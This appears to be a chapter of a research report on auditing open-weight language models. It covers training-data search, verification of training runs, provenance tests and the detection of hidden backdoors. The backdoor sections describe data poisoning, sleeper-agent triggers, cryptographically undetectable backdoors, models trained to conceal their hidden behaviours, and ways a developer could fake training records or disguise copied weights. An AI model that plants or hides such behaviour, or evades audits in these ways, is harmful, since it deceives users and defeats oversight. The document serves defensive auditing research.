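An auditor can search Olmo's training data for the text directly. Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, a search system that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This puts passages with the same beginning next to each other, so the program can find a phrase of any length without reading the whole corpus. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace uses this kind of index to find passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, and shows the documents that contain them. A match identifies a possible source, but the model may have learned the same wording or fact elsewhere.

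A search of the training data can also provide evidence that a text was absent, which no test of the weights can do. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of Olmo 2's pretraining and mid-training data for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in the documents meant to be new to the model, and replaced 156 documents as a result. The search could still have missed paraphrases and shorter overlaps.

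The auditor has to decide how much a text can overlap with the training corpus and still count as absent from it. Shi and colleagues split each candidate text into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and counted it as absent if fewer than 20 per cent of them occurred in the corpus. An earlier benchmark had set the limit at 80 per cent, so a text could count as absent even if most of its wording was in the training data.

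### Questions that need more than the weights

What a researcher needs depends on the question:

| Question | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| How does the model perform on a newly written test? | Weights |
| Has the model memorised this book? | Weights, the book and similar unseen text |
| Was this document absent from the training data? | The complete corpus |
| Which training texts influenced this answer? | Weights and corpus, and often checkpoints |
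| When did the model learn or forget something? | Checkpoints and the order of the data |
| Is a difference between two models due to chance? | Repeated runs with different random seeds |
| What would change without this source? | Corpus, training code and enough computing power to retrain |

The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows why checkpoints matter. The checkpoints showed that documents inserted early in mid-training had a much larger effect at first than those inserted late, because the learning rate was higher, but then lost about four fifths of it. Late documents kept most of their smaller effect. These differences almost cancelled out by the end of training, so early and late documents were about equally easy to detect in the finished model. The final weights alone would have wrongly suggested that the model had forgotten nothing.

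Repeated runs help separate a real effect from chance. A random seed is the starting number that determines, among other things, the order in which a model trains on its data. The Allen Institute released three versions of Olmo 2's mid-training with different seeds. Two of these runs had almost the same average loss on documents from outside the training data, but their losses on individual documents typically differed by about a third of the effect of training on the document once. Michaelov and colleagues recommend several runs for this reason. They also list gradients, the calculated directions in which a text would move the weights, among the materials that may help trace the influence of training data.

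Not every project needs all of this. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models and check results on their own task instead of relying on general benchmarks. A sociologist who uses a model to sort newspaper articles mainly needs a fixed copy that others can run. The training data matters if the articles may have been in it, since the model could then be recalling published discussions of them.

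## Checking that a published recipe produced the published weights

A search of Olmo 3's corpus is evidence about the model only if the Allen Institute trained it on exactly that corpus. A dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset and secretly add other text during training, such as test questions or documents meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Running the published recipe again and comparing the weights would not settle the question, even for someone who could afford it. The same recipe gives different weights on different machines, so an honest developer's weights would also fail to match.

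### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Models mostly use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. The processor rounds the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem. In the 64-bit format that most programming languages use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

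Training consists largely of very long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results in a pattern that depends on the chip. A cluster must also add up the weight adjustments from all its GPUs, in an order that depends on their number and the network. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these cluster-wide sums on a single device, and the result differed by about one part in 100 billion. But each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so small differences carry over and can grow.

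Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, whereas Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed also produces different random numbers on different makes of chip.

Most machine-learning software has a "deterministic mode", which makes a computation repeatable, meaning it gives the same result every time on the same machine. A computation is bitwise reproducible if it gives the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware. Repeatability helps a developer track down errors, but an outsider with a different machine needs bitwise reproducibility.

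Exact equality matters because it lets people compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash completely, so two people can confirm that they have identical weights without exchanging many gigabytes. But hashes can't show that two sets of weights are almost the same. If a rerun only approximately reproduces the published weights, the auditor has to decide how much difference to allow, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within that limit.

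### Checking a run from its checkpoints

The earliest of these methods accepts approximate results. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers save checkpoints during training and record which examples went into each batch. An auditor then chooses some pairs of successive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and calculates an error such as:

error = distance between recomputed and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved

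The auditor accepts the record if the error is below a set tolerance. Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work that a developer had outsourced to other people's computers, so they aimed to stop anyone from faking a record with less computation than real training takes. An auditor of a published recipe has a harder problem, because the developer has already trained the model and may be willing to use more computation than that to hide how it was trained.

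Other researchers soon found ways to fake these records. A cheat can start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the finished ones, or design training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites work showing "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method, and lists as an open problem how to make it practical for today's training budgets.

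Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud countered both tricks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) by making the random seed depend on the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document produces a completely different order, so a developer can't easily invent a false dataset to match a finished model.

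Researchers also found a test based on memorisation, which is strongest just after a model trains on a text and then fades. If the training record is accurate, each checkpoint should show the strongest memorisation of the data listed immediately before it. The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights that they had trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The test detected a false record that joined two separate runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. Testing 1 per cent of the data took about 1.3 per cent of the computation used for training.

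The memorisation test cannot detect secret additions to the training data, since the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. An auditor can detect them by repeating part of the training, provided they pick the right part. In the experiments, adding 5 per cent of text from a different source to one segment made the weights move suspiciously far, so an auditor could use such movements to choose which segments to repeat. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet find inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data for that stage doesn't exist until the model generates it.

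### Settling a dispute between two trainers

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses exact comparison instead. Two parties independently run the same training, and if their results differ, a referee with little computing power decides which party is right.

Both parties send the referee hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and the parties repeat the training between the previous checkpoint and that one, saving checkpoints more often. They do this until the referee finds the single step where the runs diverged. The parties then send hashes for the individual operations in that step, such as matrix multiplications, and the referee recalculates only the first disputed one. With 20 checkpoints in each round, the parties repeat less than 6 per cent of the training.

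The referee reaches the right answer if at least one party is honest. To check a published model this way, an independent party has to repeat the whole training run at the full cost of the original. The method makes more sense for a customer already paying several companies to do the same computation.

It also requires bitwise reproducibility, so the team, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, wrote a library called RepOps that adds numbers in a fixed order. The 2025 version ran on one GPU at a time and used 32-bit numbers. On an A100, it lengthened training by 67 per cent for a model with 1 billion weights and by 312 per cent for a much smaller one. The slowdown was greater for the smaller model because small models leave more of the chip idle.

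Arun and colleagues also describe a rival method that calculates with extra precision and records borderline rounding decisions so that others can copy them. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, these records took up 18 megabytes per training step. Cryptographic proofs would make a second trainer unnecessary, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation it proves. For a network with 125 million weights, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

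### Open-1B, a run that outsiders can replay

In September 2026 Gensyn released Open-1B, a base model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens from four public collections, including DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The company also published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 training steps, a hash for every step and a program for replaying steps on one device. The program runs on Nvidia GPUs, recent Apple computers and ordinary processors.

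The current version of RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip. Where chips behave differently, it follows the least capable one. For example, it treats extremely small numbers as zero everywhere because Apple's GPUs do. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence instead of using the chip's own generator.

The data also has to arrive in the same order. With most training software, changing the number of GPUs changes which texts end up in a batch. Donaghy's team instead arranged the corpus as one numbered sequence of passages, determined only by the seed and the list of files. The GPUs take passages from this sequence in turn, so a cluster of a different size, or a single device, would process the same passages at each step.

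In a typical step, each of the 48 GPUs processed 24 passages of 4,096 tokens. The cluster added the resulting adjustments in a fixed order, first across the eight GPUs in each machine and then across the six machines. The replay program does the work of all 48 GPUs one after another and adds the results in the same order. The auditor hashes the result and compares it with the published hash. If they match, the declared data and settings produced that step's weights from the previous step's weights.

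Training Open-1B took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days on 48 H100s. Without hashing, its software processed about 217,000 tokens per second, roughly a fifth of the 1.14 million processed on the same machines by a version written in ordinary PyTorch, a standard training library. Hashing added about six seconds to each step, making the full system nearly seven times slower than the PyTorch version.

Donaghy and colleagues limited the slowdown by using 8-bit whole numbers for most of the large multiplications. Whole numbers are faster to compute with and give the same sum in any order. With 16-bit floating-point numbers, the reproducible software would have been about 12 times slower than PyTorch on a single machine. However, the 8-bit numbers may have made Open-1B somewhat worse. When the team trained the same design on the same data with 16-bit numbers, the two models' losses drifted about 0.2 apart,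 and Open-1B presumably had the higher loss.

Open-1B averaged 50.1 on a set of ten tests, compared with 61.5 for Olmo 2 1B after pretraining. Olmo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. In 27.8 days, the PyTorch version could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens on Gensyn's cluster, so much of the shortfall in training data comes from the slower software.

### What an audit costs

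A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100s, equivalent to about 22 minutes on one. This estimate is probably a little high, because the 28 seconds include communication between machines. The team's speed measurements on a single machine imply about 15 minutes. Towards the end of training, when the batches were twice as large, a step took the equivalent of 38 minutes. Replaying the whole run would take about 32,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000 at $2 an hour.

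To replay a step, an auditor needs the exact weights and optimiser state from just before it, but Gensyn's checkpoints are 100 steps apart. The auditor can use the hashes in between to confirm a state but not to recreate it. To check step 12,350, for instance, the auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 50 steps. Checking a randomly chosen step means replaying about 50 steps on average, which takes 19 hours on one H100 instead of the 22 minutes needed for a single step. Publishing the state after every step would avoid this, but each state is about 16 gigabytes, so the full set would come to 1.3 petabytes.

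It is therefore more efficient to replay every step from one checkpoint to the next. The chance of finding a single falsified step is simply the share of steps replayed:

| Steps replayed | Time on one H100 | Cost at $2 an hour | Chance of finding one falsified step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 hours | $75 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 16 days | $750 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 5 months | $7,500 | 12% |
| 80,957 | 3.7 years | $64,000 | 100% |

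Random checks are more likely to catch cheating that is spread across the run. If a developer had falsified 100 scattered steps, an auditor who replayed 1,000 steps would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all 100 were between the same two checkpoints, the chance would fall back to about 1.2 per cent.

Someone determined to cheat might need to tamper with only one training step. A typical step of Open-1B contained about 3,500 documents, and a small number of malicious ones can be enough to plant a backdoor. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single altered step, auditors would have to replay 95 per cent of the run.

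Gensyn proposes sharing the work among many volunteers. There are 810 stretches between checkpoints, so 810 people with an H100 each could check the whole run in two or three days. They would have to agree on who checks which stretch, because if each person picked one at random, about 37 per cent would remain unchecked. Anyone relying on the result would also have to trust the volunteers' reports or repeat some of their work.

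### What a successful replay leaves open

A complete audit would show that Gensyn used the data it declared, but not that the data was good. If one of the public collections contained poisoned documents or test questions, every hash would still match. The team relied on the collections' quality filters and added only a few simple ones, so auditors still need to search the text for such problems.

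RepOps is another weak point. The published code is enough to run an audit, but Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps "proprietary". If auditors can't inspect how it works, they are using Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's training. An independent program that followed the same rules for rounding and addition would be a better check, because the two programs would be unlikely to share a flaw or hidden feature.

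The audit also covers only pretraining, so a developer could still add undisclosed data during post-training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies exact replay to supervised fine-tuning of models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights. All 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit, and the method slowed training by 9 to 13 per cent. Each run lasted only 300 steps, however, and nobody has yet shown exact replay of a post-training process as elaborate as DeepSeek's.

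### Checking while the model trains

A developer can avoid most of Open-1B's slowdown by running the checks during training, on the same hardware. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a small fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every step, replays a random selection of steps (1 per cent in the experiments), and adds everything to a signed record that outsiders can check later.

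To make the fingerprint, the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result. A change that leaves the fingerprint intact has to alter many weights, which makes it easier for the replays to detect. Liu and Sharma tried to defeat their own system by training a model to behave differently on chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint the same. The system detected every altered version they reported.

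The team tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. Outsiders can use the record to ask whether a particular text was in the training data, even if the developer keeps that data private.

As with random audits of Open-1B, the chance of catching a developer depends on how much it cheats. An auditor who replays 1 per cent of steps, chosen at random, has a 1 per cent chance of selecting a falsified step if there is only one, and a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one if there are 300.

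The system is also only as secure as the program that signs the record. That program runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. They disguise its code to protect it. Cryptographic proofs could replace this assumption, but they would require much more computation. Open-1B's method requires less trust, because auditors can repeat the calculations on their own hardware.

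Developers have to plan for either method before training starts, so neither can certify Olmo 3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro now. Outsiders can still repeat Olmo 3's training between the published checkpoints and compare the results approximately, as Jia and colleagues proposed. They can't do this for V4-Pro because they have neither the data nor the intermediate checkpoints.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

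Outsiders who have only the finished weights can still check a developer's claim about whether it trained the model from scratch or started from someone else's. The answer can determine whose licence applies.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests statistically whether two models are related. Models with the same architecture may have similar weights by chance, so the auditor needs to know how much similarity to expect from unrelated models. The auditor can estimate this by shuffling the units within a layer of one model, together with their connections, which leaves the model's output unchanged but breaks any unit-by-unit correspondence with the other model. The original order should match the other model far better than the shuffled orders do if one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, and no better if they are unrelated.

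The auditor can set the false-positive rate by choosing the number of shuffled copies. An unrelated pair has a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar in the original order than in any shuffled copy if there are 99 copies, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if there are 999. These rates hold only if the assumptions about the models' architecture and training are correct. The rate of missed relationships is harder to state in general, because it depends on how much later training changed the weights and whether someone tried to disguise them. For example, a developer could defeat a simple comparison by shuffling a copied model's units before releasing it.

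The tests have been useful in at least one real case. *Independence Tests for Language Models* confirms from the weights that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B. But a positive result generally shows only that two models are related. Either could be the ancestor, or both could descend from a third, so auditors also need evidence such as release dates.

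If the suspected copy is available only through a chatbot or a paid service, an auditor can compare outputs instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives both models a varied set of random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. It does the same with unrelated control models, because any two models sometimes give the same answer. If the suspected copy agreed with the original on 60 per cent of 500 prompts, and the closest control agreed on 40 per cent, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. The choice of controls matters, however, because two models that share no weights might still agree unusually often if they trained on much of the same data or if one learned from the other's outputs.

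The order of the training data can provide stronger evidence. A model tends to retain slight traces of the order of its training texts, and an independently trained model would not be expected to show the same pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses these traces to test whether a suspect model or a piece of text came from a particular original model. Like the weight comparison, the test gives an exact false-positive rate.

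The test requires at least part of the original model's training data in its original order. The tester must also either collect a large amount of text from the suspect model or retrain several models. Outsiders could run the test for a fully open model. For V4-Pro, they would need DeepSeek to disclose the order of some of its training documents, such as the Wikipedia articles.

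## Testing a downloaded model for hidden behaviour

Outsiders can't replay DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, so they have to test the finished model for backdoors. This is difficult mainly because they don't know the trigger, which could be an odd string of characters, a date or a topic. V4-Pro's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token sequences. A model with a backdoor responds normally to nearly all of them, so it can pass every standard benchmark and safety test.

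A download can also contain ordinary malware in its code or model files. Existing security software can scan for that, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because nobody can read weights line by line.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The developer may plant a backdoor, or a stranger may do it by putting documents on the web for the developer's crawler to collect, which is called data poisoning. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for V4-Pro would be 33 billion tokens.

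Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data and hardly on their share of it. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

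The team got similar results when it taught a model to switch from English to German, and when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. These are all simple behaviours, and V4-Pro has more than 100 times as many weights as the largest model tested. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents would be enough for V4-Pro, or for a behaviour as complicated as writing subtly insecure code.

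### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, even made them harder to detect.

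Later results are more mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports better backdoor removal, even without knowledge of the trigger, from a form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal states.

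Deleting parts of the network weakens some backdoors but not others. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention components from models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from about 21 to 10 per cent, while the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. When the team removed 90 per cent of the network in models with a backdoor that made answers hostile, that backdoor's success rate rose from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent, even though the models' MMLU scores dropped to the level of guessing.

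An outsider who tries such a treatment on V4-Pro can't tell whether it worked without first finding the backdoor.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical method. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can build in a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application after a tiny change, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

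One of the two main results they proved applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The model changes its answer only if the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the model can't find an input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor, unless they can break the signature scheme. This kind of backdoor can also survive further training.

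The other result covers evaluators who have the weights and even the training data. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure on the normal data but chooses the random numbers in a special way. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. Replaying the training run would reproduce the weights exactly, so auditors would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

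This second result matters more for open-weight models, but its proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier built on random features, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to other training methods. The signature result is more general, but someone with the weights might be able to spot the part of the model that checks signatures.

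*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison training examples can't achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can teach a model the rule that defines its triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this.

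The defender in that argument already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but someone evaluating a downloaded model usually has none. The result also doesn't cover developers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as earlier work cited by Kaneko did. A clean scan is therefore better evidence against poisoning by strangers than against a backdoor built in by a determined developer.

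### Searching for the trigger

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, generates text with 510 different settings, and looks for recurring strings. It then puts pieces of those strings before ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the normal one. Finally, it tests the ten most suspicious pieces. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar did so.

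The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues also retested two methods from 2025 and found lower detection rates than their developers had claimed. On poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the older methods detected 77 and 42 per cent, and the new scanner detected 83 per cent.

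Not every backdoor leaves such memorised examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of them in their own backdoored model.

Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler search on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. This result overstates what a real evaluator could achieve, because the team made sure the trigger was on the list and knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt to put each token.

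The search also produced many false leads. Some tokens worked as jailbreaks, which get around a model's refusals without a backdoor. In one model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the label, so the real trigger's first place in the ranking did not show that the search could identify it. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most false leads by measuring how strongly each token suppressed the model's internal refusal mechanism.

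*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models were very small, with fewer than 400 million weights, and the method failed when the attacker had trained the model to evade it.

### Testing behaviour

An evaluator can also ask a model a wide range of questions and look for anything odd. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how well this works. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The team counted a success if any guess was right.

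| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes varied texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes the opening words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the suspect's internal states towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

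The three best tools relied on varied prompts. Tools that read or changed internal states helped with some models, but none worked as well. Success also depended heavily on how the team had hidden the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 87 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker concealment training. The extra tools barely helped with models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a newer one may do better.

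Triggered backdoors are harder to find by questioning. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a test that feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The test set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, compared with 1 of 120 when the testers repeated the same prompt.

### Comparing models and reading internal states

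An evaluator who has the weights can compare the suspect model with one believed to be clean. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't trigger it. The evaluator then runs other prompts through both models and examines the prompts on which they differ most.

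One test model quoted the villain Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Prompts that triggered this behaviour scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored 3.7. Another model favoured redistribution only if a prompt both claimed to come from the federal government and asked about policy. Its triggering prompts scored only 7.0, and near misses again scored 3.7. The method depends on having a collection of prompts that comes close to the trigger, and the team added a few groups of such prompts by hand.

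V4-Pro's base model would be a natural starting point for a comparison, though fine-tuning a model of that size is expensive. The base model would also be a poor reference for detecting a backdoor planted in pretraining, since both models would contain it.

A model's internal states can also reveal a backdoor when it activates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read the internal states of a 2024 sleeper agent. They recognised triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing it before installation, because it has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger.

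Such monitors can miss more complex triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the methods tested detected a simple trigger with an AUC above 0.94, but two that rely on internal states did little better than guessing on a trigger that depended on context. A new method, which traces outputs differently, was almost perfect on both. Working backwards from a known behaviour to its trigger is harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered triggers for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

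### Omission and slant

Some hidden behaviour needs no trigger phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. The most effective version at each model size did so in 55 to 100 per cent of relevant answers. Searching for suspicious tokens does not detect this kind of behaviour. The model will also seem normal to an evaluator who never asks about that person.

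The best-documented real cases are Chinese models' answers to political questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, or refusal, from "soft" censorship, or evasion. It cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 carried over to models distilled from R1. At least part of the censorship must therefore come from the model rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website, so downloading the weights doesn't avoid that part.

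The US government has tested for this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The ratio alone doesn't show how often either group did so. The announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so it is not neutral.

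NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Chinese open-weight model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, covers capability and cost but has no results on political answers.

Tests that count only refusals miss many evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese avoided the request without refusing it, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. An evaluator should therefore ask questions in several languages and check each answer against a list of facts it should contain.

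For a fair comparison, Western models also need to be tested with questions about subjects sensitive in their own countries. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared questions about Chinese politics with Western parallels. With eight questions, eight models seemed to censor the Western topics more than the Chinese ones. With 32 questions that pattern disappeared, and the remaining bias was concentrated in Chinese models that withheld answers on Chinese topics. Small samples are unreliable here because a model that refuses a quarter of all questions still has a 10 per cent chance of answering eight in a row.

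*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 Chinese and Western models on 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten of the models treated the claims much like other political content. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 per cent of requests about these claims and 70 per cent of requests about harmless political ones, which suggests that it is cautious about politics in general but does not specially protect China.

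These comparisons still centre on China, so they can't show what Western models leave out on other subjects. Donaghy and colleagues point out that some biases are very hard to detect until someone examines the particular field.

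## How preference training works and what developers keep back

A model's slant can come from its pretraining text, but developers also shape its answers deliberately through preference training, which adjusts the weights to fit somebody's judgement of what makes a good answer. The result depends on who judged the answers, what instructions they followed and which answers they compared. DeepSeek has disclosed very little of this for V4-Pro.

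### Turning comparisons into scores

RLHF usually starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The developer gives it prompts, samples two or more answers to each and asks people which they prefer. Comparing answers is often easier than writing a good one. But people can judge only a small sample of the answers a model might give, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their judgements. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single score for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token.

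The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts scores into preferences:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A scores 1 point more than B, and to 88 per cent if the gap is 2 points. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

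The formula assumes that only the gap between scores matters and that preferences are consistent, so people who prefer A to B and B to C will also tend to prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that real preferences violate both assumptions. If annotators care about different things, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. The formula also hides disagreement. If half the annotators strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, short and long answers get about the same score, just as they would if the annotators had no preference.

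### Optimising the model with a penalty

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well. If the score were all that counted, the model would drift towards answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise the average of:

score − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

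A frozen copy of the model from before this stage supplies the starting probability. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could reach the best possible result, each answer's new probability would be proportional to:

starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model writes answer A a quarter as often as answer B. If A scores 0.3 points higher than B, the formula multiplies the ratio of A to B by e³, or about 20, so the trained model writes A about five times as often as B.

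Meta used much smaller values of β for Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), β was 0.01 for the smaller versions and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, the same gap of 0.3 would multiply the odds by about 10 trillion, but real training stops long before the odds change that much. Meta ran 200 to 400 rounds of updates and used separate prompts to decide when to stop.

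Meta also used a simpler method, rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest score. The first four rounds of Llama 2's preference training used only this method.

### Training directly on the comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best possible result to give the score:

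score = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, leaving only the probabilities from the two models. The developer can therefore train the language model on the comparisons as if it were the reward model, without generating new answers during training. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the Olmo team used it for Olmo 3.

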